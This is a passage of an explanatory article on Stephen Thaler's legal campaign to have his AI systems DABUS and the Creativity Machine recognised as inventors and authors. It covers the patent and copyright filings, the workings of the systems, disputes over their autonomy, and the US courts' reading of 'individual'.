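# Stephen Thaler's campaign to have AI systems recognised as inventors and authors

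## What did Stephen Thaler ask for, and what are inventors and authors in law?

Stephen Thaler is an American computer scientist who since 2018 has asked patent and copyright offices around the world to record AI systems he built as inventors and authors. He named DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", as the inventor in his patent applications, and an earlier kind of system, the Creativity Machine, as the author in his application to the US Copyright Office. Almost every office and court that has ruled on these requests has held that an inventor or author must legally be human. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the patent case in 2023 and the copyright case in 2026. Other appeals, in Canada, India and elsewhere, were still open in 2026.

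In *Can Artificial Intelligence Systems Make Patented Inventions?*, the patent lawyers Tehranchi and Huang describe Thaler as a computer scientist from Missouri. He founded and runs the company Imagination Engines, and he developed and operated both systems himself. Ryan Abbott runs the legal side of the campaign. He is a physician, a practising attorney, and a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey. Abbott leads the Artificial Inventor Project, a group of lawyers in many countries who, according to its *Team* page, all work without charge.

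These are test cases, in which Thaler and Abbott wanted a ruling. If Thaler had only wanted a patent on a food container, he would have named himself as the inventor. The theory came before the filings. Abbott had been writing about inventive computers since at least 2016, and according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Resources* page, his scholarship is the basis of the whole project.

### The requests

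The patent applications cover a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, so that several containers can lock together, and a light beacon that flashes in a particular rhythm to attract attention in an emergency. Thaler filed the container application in Britain on 17 October 2018 and the beacon application on 7 November, with parallel applications at the European Patent Office. The British forms at first stated only that Thaler was not the inventor, according to the deputy High Court judge Tappin (2025) in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. On 23 July 2019 he named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the right to the patents "by ownership of the creativity machine DABUS". After the examiner objected, Thaler added that he could not identify any person as the inventor, because DABUS alone had conceived the inventions.

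Between the two patent filings, Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine as its author and himself as the claimant, and said he had acquired the copyright through "ownership of the machine", as IPWatchdog's *Thaler Loses AI-Authorship Fight at U.S. Copyright Office* (2022) reported. IPWatchdog and Fox Rothschild's *A.I. Artwork Not Copyrightable* (2022) both date the application to 3 November 2018, while Cline Williams' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) gives May 2019. The earlier date is probably safer, since both 2022 accounts were reporting the Office's final decision.

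When Abbott (2019) announced the international filings, he said they listed the AI as the inventor and its owner as both the applicant and the prospective owner of any patent. Thaler never asked for a machine to own anything. DABUS is not a person in law, so it cannot hold property, and nobody on Thaler's side has claimed otherwise. Abbott later wrote in *Progress on AI patent legal cases* that the AI was named to protect the integrity of the patent system and the moral rights of human inventors, not to give rights to machines.

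A machine cannot sign a contract transferring its invention to somebody else, as a human inventor can. To claim DABUS's inventions for Thaler, his lawyers therefore relied on accession, the old property rule under which the owner of a cow owns its calf. Each application required the patent office to accept both that a machine could be named as the inventor and that owning the machine was enough to own its inventions. The British office refused on both grounds.

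### What a patent and a copyright give

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. It generally lasts for up to twenty years from the filing date and applies only in the country or region that granted it. In return for the patent, the applicant publishes how the invention works. The invention must be new, have some practical use, and be inventive, meaning not obvious to a skilled person in the field.

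Patent law distinguishes three roles, though one person often fills all of them. The inventor devised the invention, the applicant asks for the patent, and the owner holds it once the patent office grants it. If a chemist at a drug company finds a new compound, the chemist is the inventor and the company applies for the patent. The company may later sell the patent to a competitor, which then owns it without having invented anything. Thaler's request was unusual because he named an AI system as the inventor. His wish to own a patent on something he said he had not invented was ordinary, since most patents belong to companies, as the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* page notes.

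A patent office asks for the inventor's name chiefly because the right to a patent starts with the inventor. Anyone else who claims that right must show how they acquired it, whether through employment, a contract or an inheritance. Under section 13(2) of Britain's Patents Act 1977, the applicant must identify whoever he believes to be the inventor and, if that is somebody else, indicate how he derived his own right to the patent. If he does not, the law treats the application as withdrawn. Naming the inventor also gives credit to the person who did the work, and in the United States the owner can lose the patent if the name is false.

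Patent offices do not usually check whether the named inventor is the true one, and some countries do not require a name at all. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, Israel and Austria are among them. Cyprus and Monaco have reported that they allow a company to be an inventor. The test for who counts as an inventor also differs between countries. American law requires conception, the formation in the mind of a definite and complete idea of the invention, while some other systems require less.

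Patent offices check the inventor's name during formal examination, which confirms that the papers are in order. Substantive examination separately checks that the invention is new and inventive. Some offices, including South Africa's, carry out only the formal check. Thaler's lawyers went to Britain first because its office can give a preliminary view on the substance before it deals with the inventor's name. Both applications passed, and the Artificial Inventor Project takes this to mean that a patent would ordinarily have followed. The merit of the container and the beacon is less settled than that, because the Project infers a lot from a preliminary view. Thyagarajan's *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law?* reports that the Indian Patent Office examined the combined application and found in April 2026 that its nine surviving claims lacked an inventive step.

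Copyright protects a text, a picture, a piece of music or another work against copying. In most countries it arises when the work is created, without an application. The right normally belongs first to the author, who can sell it or give it away, and it normally lasts for the author's life plus fifty or seventy years. US copyright law also treats an employer as the author of what its staff create in their jobs, whereas US patent law does not treat an employer as the inventor. Thaler sought copyright registration in Washington, an official record that American owners generally need before they can sue someone for copying.

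### AI-generated and AI-assisted

Thaler's campaign depends on the factual claim that no human did the inventing. Abbott defines "AI-generated inventions" as those an AI produces autonomously, where no natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company) would qualify as an inventor in the traditional sense. An AI-assisted invention is one that a human made using an AI system as a tool, and that human is the inventor in law. Singh, Sareen and Joshi's *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* describes guidelines in the United States, the European Union and India under which people who contribute to such inventions can still claim patent rights.

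The difference between the two depends on what the human did, so an identical container could fall into either category. In the statement he filed in Britain, much of which Tappin reproduces, Thaler conceded that a person might qualify as the inventor by developing a program to solve a particular problem, by skilfully selecting the data for the machine, or by recognising that the output was inventive. But he denied that anyone had done any of this for DABUS. He said he had built the machine for no particular problem and trained it only on general knowledge of the field, and that DABUS itself had identified what was new and important. The British courts accepted these claims as true for the purposes of the case without testing them.

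He made the same kind of claim about the picture. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the US Supreme Court, filed by Abbott, asked whether anyone can have copyright in AI output to which no human made a direct, traditional authorial contribution. This question is wider than who should be named as the author, because if the answer is no, the picture has no copyright owner, whoever the application names.

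### From one application to eighteen jurisdictions

No office grants a worldwide patent, but the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) lets an applicant file a single international application that secures a filing date in all the member countries. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, administers the system but does not grant patents. An applicant who has already filed at a patent office can keep that original date by filing the international application within twelve months. In most countries, the applicant then has thirty months from the original date to enter the "national phase", which means taking the application to each office separately. Each office then applies its own law.

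Thaler kept closely to this timetable. He merged the container and the beacon into one international application on 17 September 2019, a month before the twelve months ran out. It entered the national phase in Britain on 16 April 2021, one day short of thirty months after the first filing. A few applications took other routes; he had filed directly in the United States in July 2019. The Artificial Inventor Project counts eighteen jurisdictions. Since the treaty leaves each country's rules on inventors alone, the same papers naming the same machine went before eighteen different bodies of law, which allows an unusually controlled comparison between them.

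Copyright has no equivalent route, so Thaler has had to apply country by country. In the United States, the Copyright Office's Review Board issued its final refusal on 14 February 2022, and he sued that June. Judge Beryl Howell ruled against him on 18 August 2023 (Artificial Inventor Project, *Appellant's Opening Brief*, 2024). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld her ruling on 18 March 2025, in an opinion by Judge Millett (2025), and two months later the full court refused to rehear the case (D.C. Circuit, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). The Supreme Court denied certiorari on 2 March 2026, meaning that it declined to hear the case (Mills, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, 2026). The denial left the appeals court's ruling in place without deciding whether it was correct.

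The newest proceedings are in India, where Thaler applied to register the same picture but named DABUS as the author instead of the Creativity Machine, according to Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*. The two names overlap, since the British patent form had already called DABUS a "creativity machine". On 31 August 2026 the Indian Copyright Office accepted that the picture was original, but it refused to enter a machine as author and gave Thaler the chance to correct that entry. Business Standard's *AI Copyright* (2026) reports that the application failed because he kept DABUS as author. He appealed, and on 26 November the Delhi High Court asked the Office to respond. Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* gives March 2027 for the next hearing.

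### Chronology

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | Britain, European Patent Office | Thaler applies for a patent on the food container |
| 3 November 2018 | United States | Thaler applies to register the picture |
| 7 November 2018 | Britain, European Patent Office | Thaler applies for a patent on the beacon |
| 23 July 2019 | Britain | Thaler names DABUS as inventor |
| 17 September 2019 | International (PCT) | Thaler files the combined application |
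| 4 December 2019 | Britain | Intellectual Property Office rejects DABUS as inventor |
| July 2021 | South Africa | Patent office grants a patent with DABUS as inventor |
| 30 July 2021 | Australia | Federal Court judge rules for Thaler |
| 21 December 2021 | European Patent Office | Board of Appeal dismisses Thaler's appeal |
| 14 February 2022 | United States | Copyright Office's Review Board issues its final refusal |
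| 13 April 2022 | Australia | Full Federal Court reverses the 2021 ruling |
| 5 August 2022 | United States | Federal Circuit upholds the patent refusal |
| March 2023 | New Zealand | High Court upholds the patent refusal |
| 24 April 2023 | United States | Supreme Court declines the patent case |
| 18 August 2023 | United States | District court upholds the copyright refusal |
| 20 December 2023 | Britain | Supreme Court dismisses Thaler's patent appeal |
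| 16 May 2024 | South Korea | Seoul High Court rules against Thaler |
| 11 June 2024 | Germany | Federal Court of Justice lets the application proceed with a human inventor |
| 18 March 2025 | United States | D.C. Circuit upholds the copyright refusal |
| 26 June 2025 | Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court lets the application proceed with Thaler as inventor |
| 1 September 2025 | Britain | High Court rejects a later application naming Thaler as inventor |
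| December 2025 | Canada | Thaler appeals against the patent refusal |
| February 2026 | European Patent Office | Board of Appeal upholds the refusal of a second application |
| 2 March 2026 | United States | Supreme Court declines the copyright case |
| 4 March 2026 | Japan | Supreme Court dismisses Thaler's patent appeal |
| 15 April 2026 | India | Patent Office refuses the patent |
| 30 July 2026 | India | Delhi High Court asks the Patent Office to respond to Thaler's appeal |
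| 31 August 2026 | India | Copyright Office refuses to register DABUS as author |
| 26 November 2026 | India | Delhi High Court asks the Copyright Office to respond to Thaler's appeal |

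## How are DABUS and the Creativity Machine said to work, and did they create on their own?

Most of what outsiders know about the two machines comes from Thaler's own patents, papers and company web pages. These cover the design in some detail, but they contain much less about the occasions when the machines supposedly came up with the food container, flashing beacon and picture at issue in the lawsuits.

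### The Creativity Machine

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths, called weights, until the network gives the right output for each example, such as the word "cow" for a picture of a cow. Thaler's idea was to disturb a trained network and look at what it produced.

Thaler published an early experiment in the journal *Neural Networks* in January 1995, according to Imagination Engines' *IEI History*. He gave a simple trained network no meaningful input and disturbed its connections. It mostly produced patterns from its training, but sometimes it produced one that was not in its training, which Thaler calls a confabulation, or false memory. The Creativity Machine is a way of producing many confabulations and keeping the useful ones.

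Thaler (1997), in *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information*, the patent on the machine, described a pair of networks. He called one the imagination engine and the other the alert associative center, though he later used the simpler word "critic". The process runs as follows:

1. A person trains the imagination engine on examples from one field.
2. The machine adds noise, meaning random changes to the engine's inputs, weights or internal activity. Under light noise the engine reproduces what it learned. Under heavier noise it combines features that never occurred together, so an engine trained on pictures of animals yields intact cows and birds at first and a flying cow later.
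3. Each output goes to the critic, which has its own training in what counts as useful or attractive. The critic scores the output, and the machine keeps those that pass.
4. The critic can send signals back to the imagination engine, for instance to change the amount of noise.

A later version, patented in 2008, also reinforces the confabulations that score well, so that new ideas can build on old ones. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* points out that Thaler is the named human inventor on both patents.

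The examples in the 1997 patent include coffee mugs, cars, and musical phrases from a network trained on three children's songs. One car had to get at least 30 miles per gallon, cost less than $25,000, and score well on user satisfaction. Another had to reach 60 miles per hour in under eight seconds and have a top speed of at least 150.

Thaler called this process "totally autonomous", and in one sense it is, because a network now picks out the interesting results, a job done by a human operator in earlier experiments. But the same patent states that the critic selects by "predetermined criteria". People decided that the car should be cheap and economical, and people chose the examples. According to an account quoted in Soho the Dog's *The Merry-Go-Round Broke Down* (2007), Thaler smiled or frowned at what he heard while training a Creativity Machine to write music. The critic network learned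 his taste from these reactions, and the machine then did its own selecting on that basis.

Thaler had also claimed a machine invention long before DABUS. According to Clifford Chance's *AI and Patents* (2019), US patent 5,852,815 was granted in his name more than twenty years earlier, and he said only after the grant that the Creativity Machine had created the invention by itself. The patent office did not know of the claim, so nobody tested it at the time.

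### DABUS

Thaler applied for a US patent on DABUS in January 2015, under the title *Device and Method for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience* (Thaler, 2015). He justified the new design on practical grounds, writing that a critic has trouble keeping up with everything an imagination engine produces as the engine grows or splits into many smaller networks. The patent office granted the patent on 24 September 2019 as number 10,423,875, under the title *Electro-optical device and method for identifying and inducing topological states*.

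The Creativity Machine has one large generating network, while DABUS has many small ones, which Thaler calls neural modules. Each module holds related memories, for example of words, images or sounds. Noise within and between the modules makes them constantly connect and disconnect. A chain of connected modules represents a compound idea, and more modules may then join the chain to represent its consequences.

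Imagination Engines illustrates this with a toothbrush. In 1996 a Creativity Machine worked on toothbrush design by varying the number, grouping, angle and stiffness of the bristles. The company now concedes that the problem was "already half solved", because people had put bristles on handles for centuries. It argues that DABUS could have arrived at the idea of the toothbrush itself by linking modules for "hog whiskers", "embedded in" and "bamboo stalk". A second chain would then form from that idea, leading from scraping teeth to removing food, limiting bacteria and avoiding tooth decay.

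Some modules, called "hot buttons", hold memories of especially important things or events. If a chain of consequences reaches a desirable hot button, the system strengthens the whole chain, including the idea that started it. Undesirable consequences weaken it. Imagination Engines' *The Recent Leap from Conscious to Sentient Machines* (2021) adds that two desirable hot buttons strengthen the chain more than one does, and that a good and a bad consequence cancel out. After many rounds, only the reinforced chains survive, as long-term memories. A user can then question the system about what it has accumulated.

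The strengthening works through what Thaler calls simulated neurotransmitters, named after the chemicals that carry signals in the brain. In the 2015 application, he describes them as disturbances to the weights or the artificial neurons, applied across the whole system at once.

Thousands of chains form and dissolve in DABUS, so it also needs a way to find the promising ones. Thaler named the component that does this the thalamobot, after the thalamus, a relay station in the brain. Screens display the state of the swarm, and cameras send the picture to the thalamobot. A camera captures the whole display at once, while a cable between computers would have to carry the same data piece by piece.

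The thalamobot then applies a novelty filter. This is a network trained to reproduce its own input, and it does so well only for patterns like those it has met before. Thaler measures the failure by the reconstruction error,

δ = |P_in − P_out|,

the distance between the pattern that goes in and the pattern that comes out. A small δ means a familiar pattern, and a large δ means an unusual one. The thalamobot passes the unusual patterns on for evaluation. If nothing good turns up, it raises the noise. If something does, it can stop the noise and store the result.

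Thaler gave the method its current name in *Vast Topological Learning and Sentient AGI* (2021). "Topological" refers to which modules have linked together and in what shape. In a Creativity Machine, an idea is a pattern of activity across the neurons of one network, whereas in DABUS it is a chain of linked modules. According to Imagination Engines, this lets DABUS absorb general knowledge and then form ideas in many fields, while the Creativity Machine mostly adjusted a design somebody had given it.

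Thaler's texts give different accounts of how new DABUS is. The company's website calls it "an altogether different proposition" from a Creativity Machine, with no separate generator or critic. In the 2015 application, however, Thaler introduced the system as an improved way of running Creativity Machines, and several of the patent claims he drafted include a critic. The application is probably the better guide. DABUS looks like a substantial redesign of the Creativity Machine, and it still involves generating, filtering and scoring.

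DABUS's size is hard to judge. When the patent was granted, Imagination Engines announced that it had scaled the method to trillions of artificial neurons, "the largest artificial neural systems in the world", but gave no measurements. Weber's *The inventor who fell in love with his AI* describes a small, dark room stacked with computers and monitors, above a polygraph-testing company in suburban St Louis.

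### Is DABUS sentient?

DABUS's full name implies that it is sentient, meaning able to feel. In the 1997 patent, Thaler had already credited the Creativity Machine with the equivalent of free will and a stream of consciousness. In March 2021 his company went further and announced "an arguably sentient machine".

Thaler's argument starts from introspection. When people see or imagine something, a series of related memories follows and gives the experience its emotional tone, such as a warm glow if the memories are pleasant or dread if they are unpleasant. In DABUS, one chain of modules sets off another, and if the second chain reaches a hot button, the whole system changes state. Thaler regards this reaction as the machine's subjective feeling about its own idea.

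There are good reasons to doubt that the system has feelings. Described without the biological vocabulary, it is a program that strengthens some connections and weakens others according to a signal. Much ordinary machine learning does the same with reward signals, and hardly anyone takes that alone as a sign of feeling. Calling the signal a neurotransmitter adds nothing to it. Thaler was also more careful in his 2015 application than his company was in its announcements. He accepted there that private sensations are difficult to duplicate in a machine, and wrote that in his system "this phenomenon is simulated".

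Functionalist philosophers, who hold that a feeling is whatever plays the right role in a system, could reply that a good enough simulation of feeling is feeling. That position is respectable, but someone would still have to show in enough detail that the chains in DABUS play the role that feelings play in an animal. A resemblance noticed through introspection is far from enough to show this.

The lawsuits do not depend on the claim that DABUS is sentient. A machine could devise a container without feeling anything, and Thaler's lawyers have never asked a court to find that DABUS feels. The claim matters mainly because it affects how much weight to give Thaler's other descriptions of his machine, for which he is also almost the only witness.

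### The container and the beacon

Both inventions appear in the combined international application, which the Government of Canada published as *Food Container and Devices and Methods for Attracting Enhanced Attention* (2020). It has twenty claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent would protect. Nine cover the container and eleven cover the beacon.

The container is roughly cylindrical, with a flexible wall of uniform thickness. The wall has a fractal profile, meaning that similar shapes repeat at different sizes. Because the thickness is uniform, every pit on the outside is a bulge on the inside, and vice versa. In some versions the bulges have heads wider than their necks, so a bulge on one container locks into a pit on another. Squeezing the containers releases them. In other versions the fit is loose, and a dab of adhesive holds the containers together.

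Thaler says that containers that lock together need no plastic rings or cardboard sleeves. He also says that the rough surface is easier to grip and that its larger area helps heat pass in or out. The wall could be made of metal, plastic, pasta, dough or licorice.

The term "fractal" is used loosely here. A mathematical fractal repeats without end, but the profile in the separate US application, *Food Container*, need only repeat over "two or more size scales". The interlocking itself was not new either. The combined application cites an earlier German document, DE 10004386, on food and drink containers with walls shaped to lock together. This left Thaler to claim mainly the wall's fractal shape and the use of its flexibility to separate the containers.

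The beacon is a lamp that flashes in an irregular rhythm, which Thaler calls a "neural flame". Two figures define the rhythm: a frequency of about four hertz, or four per second, and a fractal dimension of about one-half. To produce it, a processor runs a random walk. Every 300 milliseconds a value moves up or down by one equal step, at random, and whenever it crosses a fixed threshold the lamp flashes. The fractal dimension D measures how densely the flashes fill the time:

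D = ln(number of crossings) / ln(number of 300-millisecond intervals).

A lamp that flashed at every step would have a D of 1, and a lamp that flashed only once would have a D of 0. At one-half, the number of flashes is the square root of the number of steps. With steps of 300 milliseconds, that makes about 10 flashes in half a minute (100 steps) and about 20 in two minutes (400 steps). The four hertz must therefore be the rate of steps, not the average rate of flashes, and it is rounded up from about 3.3 a second. The processor generates many flash sequences, keeps those with a D near one-half, and draws from them at random to drive the lamp.

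Thaler reasons that people soon learn to ignore a regular flash because they can predict the next one, while an irregular flash keeps registering as an anomaly. If D falls well below one-half, the flashes become so rare that someone looking around may miss them. He writes that rhythms with a D of one-half preferentially attract the attention of human test subjects. He also cites material from NASA's Ames Research Center for the claim that the eye is most sensitive to flicker of four to eight hertz. He proposes using the lamp in emergencies and in candle-like religious objects that celebrate a "cosmic consciousness".

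### Did DABUS invent them without a human?

Thaler told the British patent office in 2019 that DABUS had only general training and recognised the inventions by itself, and his position has hardly changed since. In the same statement, which Tappin quotes, he argued that if a person had received the same training and come up with the container, that person, not the teacher, would be the inventor. Jeong reports in *"Still Premature" KIPO Declares AI Inventions and Patent Applications 'Invalid'* that the Korean patent office understood Thaler to claim that he knew nothing about the inventions.

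Some points support Thaler's account. His analogy with teaching is fair, since giving a pupil a general education does not make a teacher the inventor of whatever the pupil later devises. The published design of DABUS also fits his account, because a swarm of modules that link up at random needs no assigned problem. The Artificial Inventor Project adds that a false statement about the inventor can bring criminal penalties in the United States and Canada, so an applicant who believes that a machine did the work has a reason to disclose it. However, a test case needed an invention without a human inventor, which also gave Thaler a reason to credit the machine.

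No court or patent office has established what happened. The British courts took Thaler's account as true because the patent office had no power to question it, and Lord Kitchin, who gave the UK Supreme Court's reasons, wrote that the question whether DABUS in fact created the inventions had "never been investigated". Others have nevertheless repeated the claim as fact. Xie (2023), in *AI Inventorship*, introduced an interview with Thaler by describing DABUS as a machine that "did not operate from any human input". That goes further than what Thaler has told the patent offices, which is that he built, trained and used the machine.

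In March 2021, a subcommittee of epi, the institute of European patent attorneys, wrote in the journal *epi Information* that Thaler had in no way explained DABUS's contribution, which "appears spurious". It complained that he had not described how the machine devised the inventions, either in the patent specification or at any later stage of the procedure.

The text of the application supports this, and it also somewhat weakens the case that DABUS devised the beacon on its own. Thaler explains the choice of rhythm by a theory that original ideas form in the brain at about four hertz and with a fractal dimension of about one-half. He supports the theory largely by citing his own publications from 1997 to 2017, and he had already discussed the fractal dimension of disturbed networks in the 2015 application for DABUS. So the two numbers that define the beacon come from Thaler's own research,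 and the step left to DABUS was to make a lamp flash at that rhythm. That step might still be inventive. But the match with Thaler's research is hard to reconcile with the statement that DABUS had no special training relevant to the invention, unless DABUS reached the same numbers by another route, which Thaler has not described.

At one point the application does credit a machine with an idea. Thaler writes that "this very neural paradigm" has proposed using the flicker in a religious object. But the paradigm he has just named is the Creativity Machine, and the idea is for a secondary use of the lamp.

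The container is harder to assess because the application contains no comparable evidence of where the idea came from. Some versions of the wall follow a random walk, the same mathematical process that drives the beacon. The repetition may come from DABUS or from Thaler, and the application does not show which.

The claim that DABUS recognised the inventions as new matters in law because the EPO Boards of Appeal, in *T 0528/25* (2026), described identifying an invention's novelty and importance as the core work of an inventor. But a novelty filter only picks out patterns that differ from those the system has already encountered, while a patent requires an invention that differs from everything already available to the public. DABUS could flag an interlocking container as new because nobody had shown it the German document.

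An idea counts as important, and survives in DABUS, if its consequences reach a hot button, but the company's descriptions also leave open who decides what the hot buttons are. If Thaler picked them, he set the standard of value, much as he did when he smiled and frowned at the music machine. His case is stronger if they emerged from general training. It would also help to know how many other ideas DABUS had stored when someone questioned it, and who chose these two. A log of the run, the training material and a list of the hot buttons would resolve most of these questions.

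In slides for an international meeting, the Korean Intellectual Property Office (KIPO, 2024) described what people normally do when an AI system helps to invent. It divided the work into five steps: collecting and processing the training data, choosing the type of model, training and evaluating it, adjusting the training settings, and filtering the output. In its example, the design of a new chair, people label pictures of existing chairs and pick a suitable model. They repeat the training and adjust its settings until the designs differ enough from the originals, then select the final chair from the system's output. The office also counted some 200,000 AI-related patents from 2000 to 2018 and put the number of AI-generated ones at one or two, with a question mark.

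This checklist is useful, but it is a general chart that was not based on inspecting DABUS, so it cannot show that Thaler did all these things in 2018. The Seoul Administrative Court went further in 2023. WIPS's *AI DABUS vs KIPO, the decision of the 2nd trial* (2024) reports that the court found that a significant human contribution could be confirmed in these specific inventions, and doubted that AI could yet invent without human help. According to Jeong, seven patent offices, including those of the United States, China and Europe, had agreed on much the same doubt at a conference in December 2021. They were judging the technology of the time, so their view is some evidence about a machine that supposedly invented in 2018, but very little about what AI can do now.

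Legal scholars have pressed the same objection, most persistently Daria Kim of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. When an Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, Kim, Drexl and colleagues (2021) replied in *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors* that the ruling rested mostly on unverified assumptions about the machine. Kim then worked with technical specialists on a broader paper. In *Clarifying Assumptions About Artificial Intelligence Before Revolutionising Patent Law*, Kim, Alber and colleagues examined common beliefs about machine learning and sought to replace the image of systems that invent by themselves with a more realistic account of people and computers solving problems together. On this view, the courts have been debating autonomous AI inventors that may never have existed.

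The European judges came close to this view in 2026, when they wrote that developing an invention with AI "also requires some human input or influence". They also reported that a Swiss court had found enough human input in Thaler's case, because he had helped to provide the data and the training and had recognised that the results were inventions. The finding that he recognised the inventions directly contradicts his own statement. It is also an inference, though a plausible one, because neither court examined the machine.

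DABUS's autonomy is unproven, and doubtful in the case of the beacon. The machine may well have produced the raw combination of ideas behind each invention, but Thaler has not shown that nobody steered it towards those combinations or picked them out afterwards.

### Who made the picture?

There is even less evidence about *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Thaler told the law firm Mayer Brown that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the image afterwards. The firm reported this in an update to *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026), its note on the end of the US copyright case.

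The lack of a prompt is weaker evidence of independent creation for a Creativity Machine than it would be for a present-day image generator, whose users contribute mainly by typing instructions. A Creativity Machine doesn't need instructions because the people who run it make their choices earlier, when they select the pictures to train it on and teach the critic what to prefer. Thaler could have made all those choices and still truthfully say that he never prompted it.

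It is unclear which machine made the picture. Mayer Brown calls both the author in the copyright case and the inventor in the patent case "his AI system", so a reader could easily mistake them for one machine. Thaler's own filings could cause the same mistake, since he named different machines as the author in Washington and in India. When he had to explain to the European Patent Office how DABUS works, he referred it to the two Creativity Machine patents along with the DABUS application.

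## Why did the United States refuse the patents?

The United States refused Thaler's patents because the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and two courts concluded that an inventor under the federal Patent Act must be a human being. The outcome depended on the meaning of the word "individual" in the Act. Thaler's applications therefore failed even if everything he wrote about his machine, DABUS, was true, and neither the USPTO nor the courts decided whether it had invented anything.

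### The applications

Thaler filed two applications on 29 July 2019, one for the beacon and one for the container. In the form's fields for the inventor's name, he entered "DABUS" as the given name and "Invention generated by artificial intelligence" as the family name, and he gave his own postal address as the inventor's, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in *Thaler v. Hirshfeld* (2021).

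Thaler filed two more documents to cover steps that a machine cannot take. American law normally requires the inventor to sign an oath or declaration, but it accepts a substitute statement from somebody else if, for example, the inventor is dead, legally incapable or impossible to find. Thaler signed one on the ground that DABUS was "under legal incapacity". He also filed an assignment, a document transferring the machine's rights to him, and signed it both for DABUS and for himself. Since DABUS could not receive payment for the transfer, he acknowledged receiving it on the machine's behalf.

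The assignment was a weak point in Thaler's case because a machine that cannot own property had no rights to transfer to him. The USPTO's *Decision on Petition* (2020) raised this doubt in a footnote but did not pursue it. Abbott's *Plaintiff-Appellant Stephen Thaler's Reply Brief* (2022) relied instead on Thaler's ownership of the machine, as Thaler had done in Britain. No American court ruled on that argument, because Thaler lost solely for naming the machine as the inventor.

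### The Patent Office's decision

On 8 August 2019 the Office notified Thaler that his applications were incomplete because they did not give the inventor's legal name, and gave him two months to supply one. He petitioned the Office's director to withdraw the notice, lost in December, and asked for reconsideration in January 2020. The final refusal is dated 22 April 2020, though some accounts give 27 April, the day the Office published it (AIPLA, *USPTO Says AI Can't Be Named Inventor on Patent*, 2020). The applications never passed the completeness check, so the Office did not examine whether the beacon and the container were new or inventive.

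The USPTO relied first on the wording of the Patent Act, which refers to the inventor as an "individual" and a "person" and uses the pronouns "himself" and "herself". It then cited earlier rulings in which the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had called conception a mental act, and reasoned that only a natural person can perform such an act. This second argument is much easier to challenge, because it rests on the assumption that nothing in a machine could count as a mind.

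Thaler complained that the Office was pushing him to name a human who had not invented anything. The Office denied this and said that naming such a person would also break the law. If his account of how the inventions were made was accurate, he could not lawfully name anyone or anything as the inventor, and nobody could have the patents.

Thaler also argued that the Office had implicitly approved DABUS's way of inventing when it granted him patents on the machine. The Office replied that a patent on a camera does not allow the camera to hold a copyright. The comparison is slightly off because Thaler never wanted DABUS to hold any rights, but the reply would work just as well if the Office had said that a patent on a camera does not make the camera the photographer.

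### The district court

Thaler sued in the federal district court in Virginia on 6 August 2020 under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or contrary to law. The court relied on the Office's file and took his factual statements as true. According to the Office's brief in the later appeal, *Corrected Combined Brief and Supplemental Appendix for the Defendants-Appellees* (Rasheed, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2022), Thaler's lawyer described DABUS at the hearing as a collection of source code and not a physical object. That description seems inconsistent with the design Thaler had patented, which uses screens and cameras, but this did not affect the result.

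Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Thaler on 2 September 2021. She gave weight to the Office's reading of the Act because she found it careful and reasonable, and said she would have read the Act the same way regardless. Thaler argued that the Office had no evidence that Congress meant to prohibit patents on AI-generated inventions. Brinkema replied that he had "the burden exactly backwards". Since "individual" ordinarily means a human being, she reasoned, he had to show that Congress meant something wider.

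Thaler also said that Congress had legislated long before machines could invent. Brinkema pointed out that Congress added the definition of an inventor in 2011, when AI already existed. This is a weak answer, because the existence of AI in 2011 does not show that Congress had thought about machine inventors. But Thaler needed some positive sign that Congress wanted a wider meaning, and if Congress never considered the question, it gave no such sign.

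At the end of her opinion, Brinkema wrote that AI might one day be sophisticated enough to satisfy accepted meanings of inventorship, but that the time "has not yet arrived". She had just quoted a 2020 USPTO report in which most public commenters said that AI could not invent without human intervention. Her decision did not depend on any of this, because she had already accepted Thaler's account of DABUS for the purposes of the case and, on her reading of the Act, a machine could not be an individual however sophisticated it was.

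Abbott said afterwards that patent protection for such inventions was now available only outside the United States, as Bloomberg's *Only Humans, Not AI Machines, Get a U.S. Patent, Judge Says* (2021) reported. Five weeks earlier, an Australian judge had ruled in Thaler's favour.

### How the Federal Circuit read "individual"

The Federal Circuit heard the appeal on 6 June 2022. Abbott's main argument was about policy, according to Holland & Knight (2022). The three judges rejected it on 5 August, in an opinion by Judge Leonard Stark. The case was by then called *Thaler v. Vidal*, after the Office's new director, Katherine Vidal.

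In *Thaler v. Vidal*, Stark (2022) began with the 2011 definition of the inventor as the individual, or the individuals collectively, who "invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention". The Act does not define "individual", so he looked at how the Supreme Court had read the word in another statute.

That statute was the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows lawsuits against "an individual" who commits torture under the authority of a foreign nation. The family of the late Azzam Rahim had used it to sue the Palestinian Authority. Sotomayor (2012), in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*, held for the Supreme Court that "individual" covers only natural persons, so the family could not sue an organisation. As Stark recounts it, she reasoned first from ordinary speech, in which "the individual went to the store" always refers to a human being, and also from the Dictionary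 Act, a law on how to read federal statutes. That Act says "person" and "whoever" include companies and partnerships "as well as individuals", which implies that individuals are different from companies. Congress can give "individual" a wider meaning, but a court needs some indication that it did.

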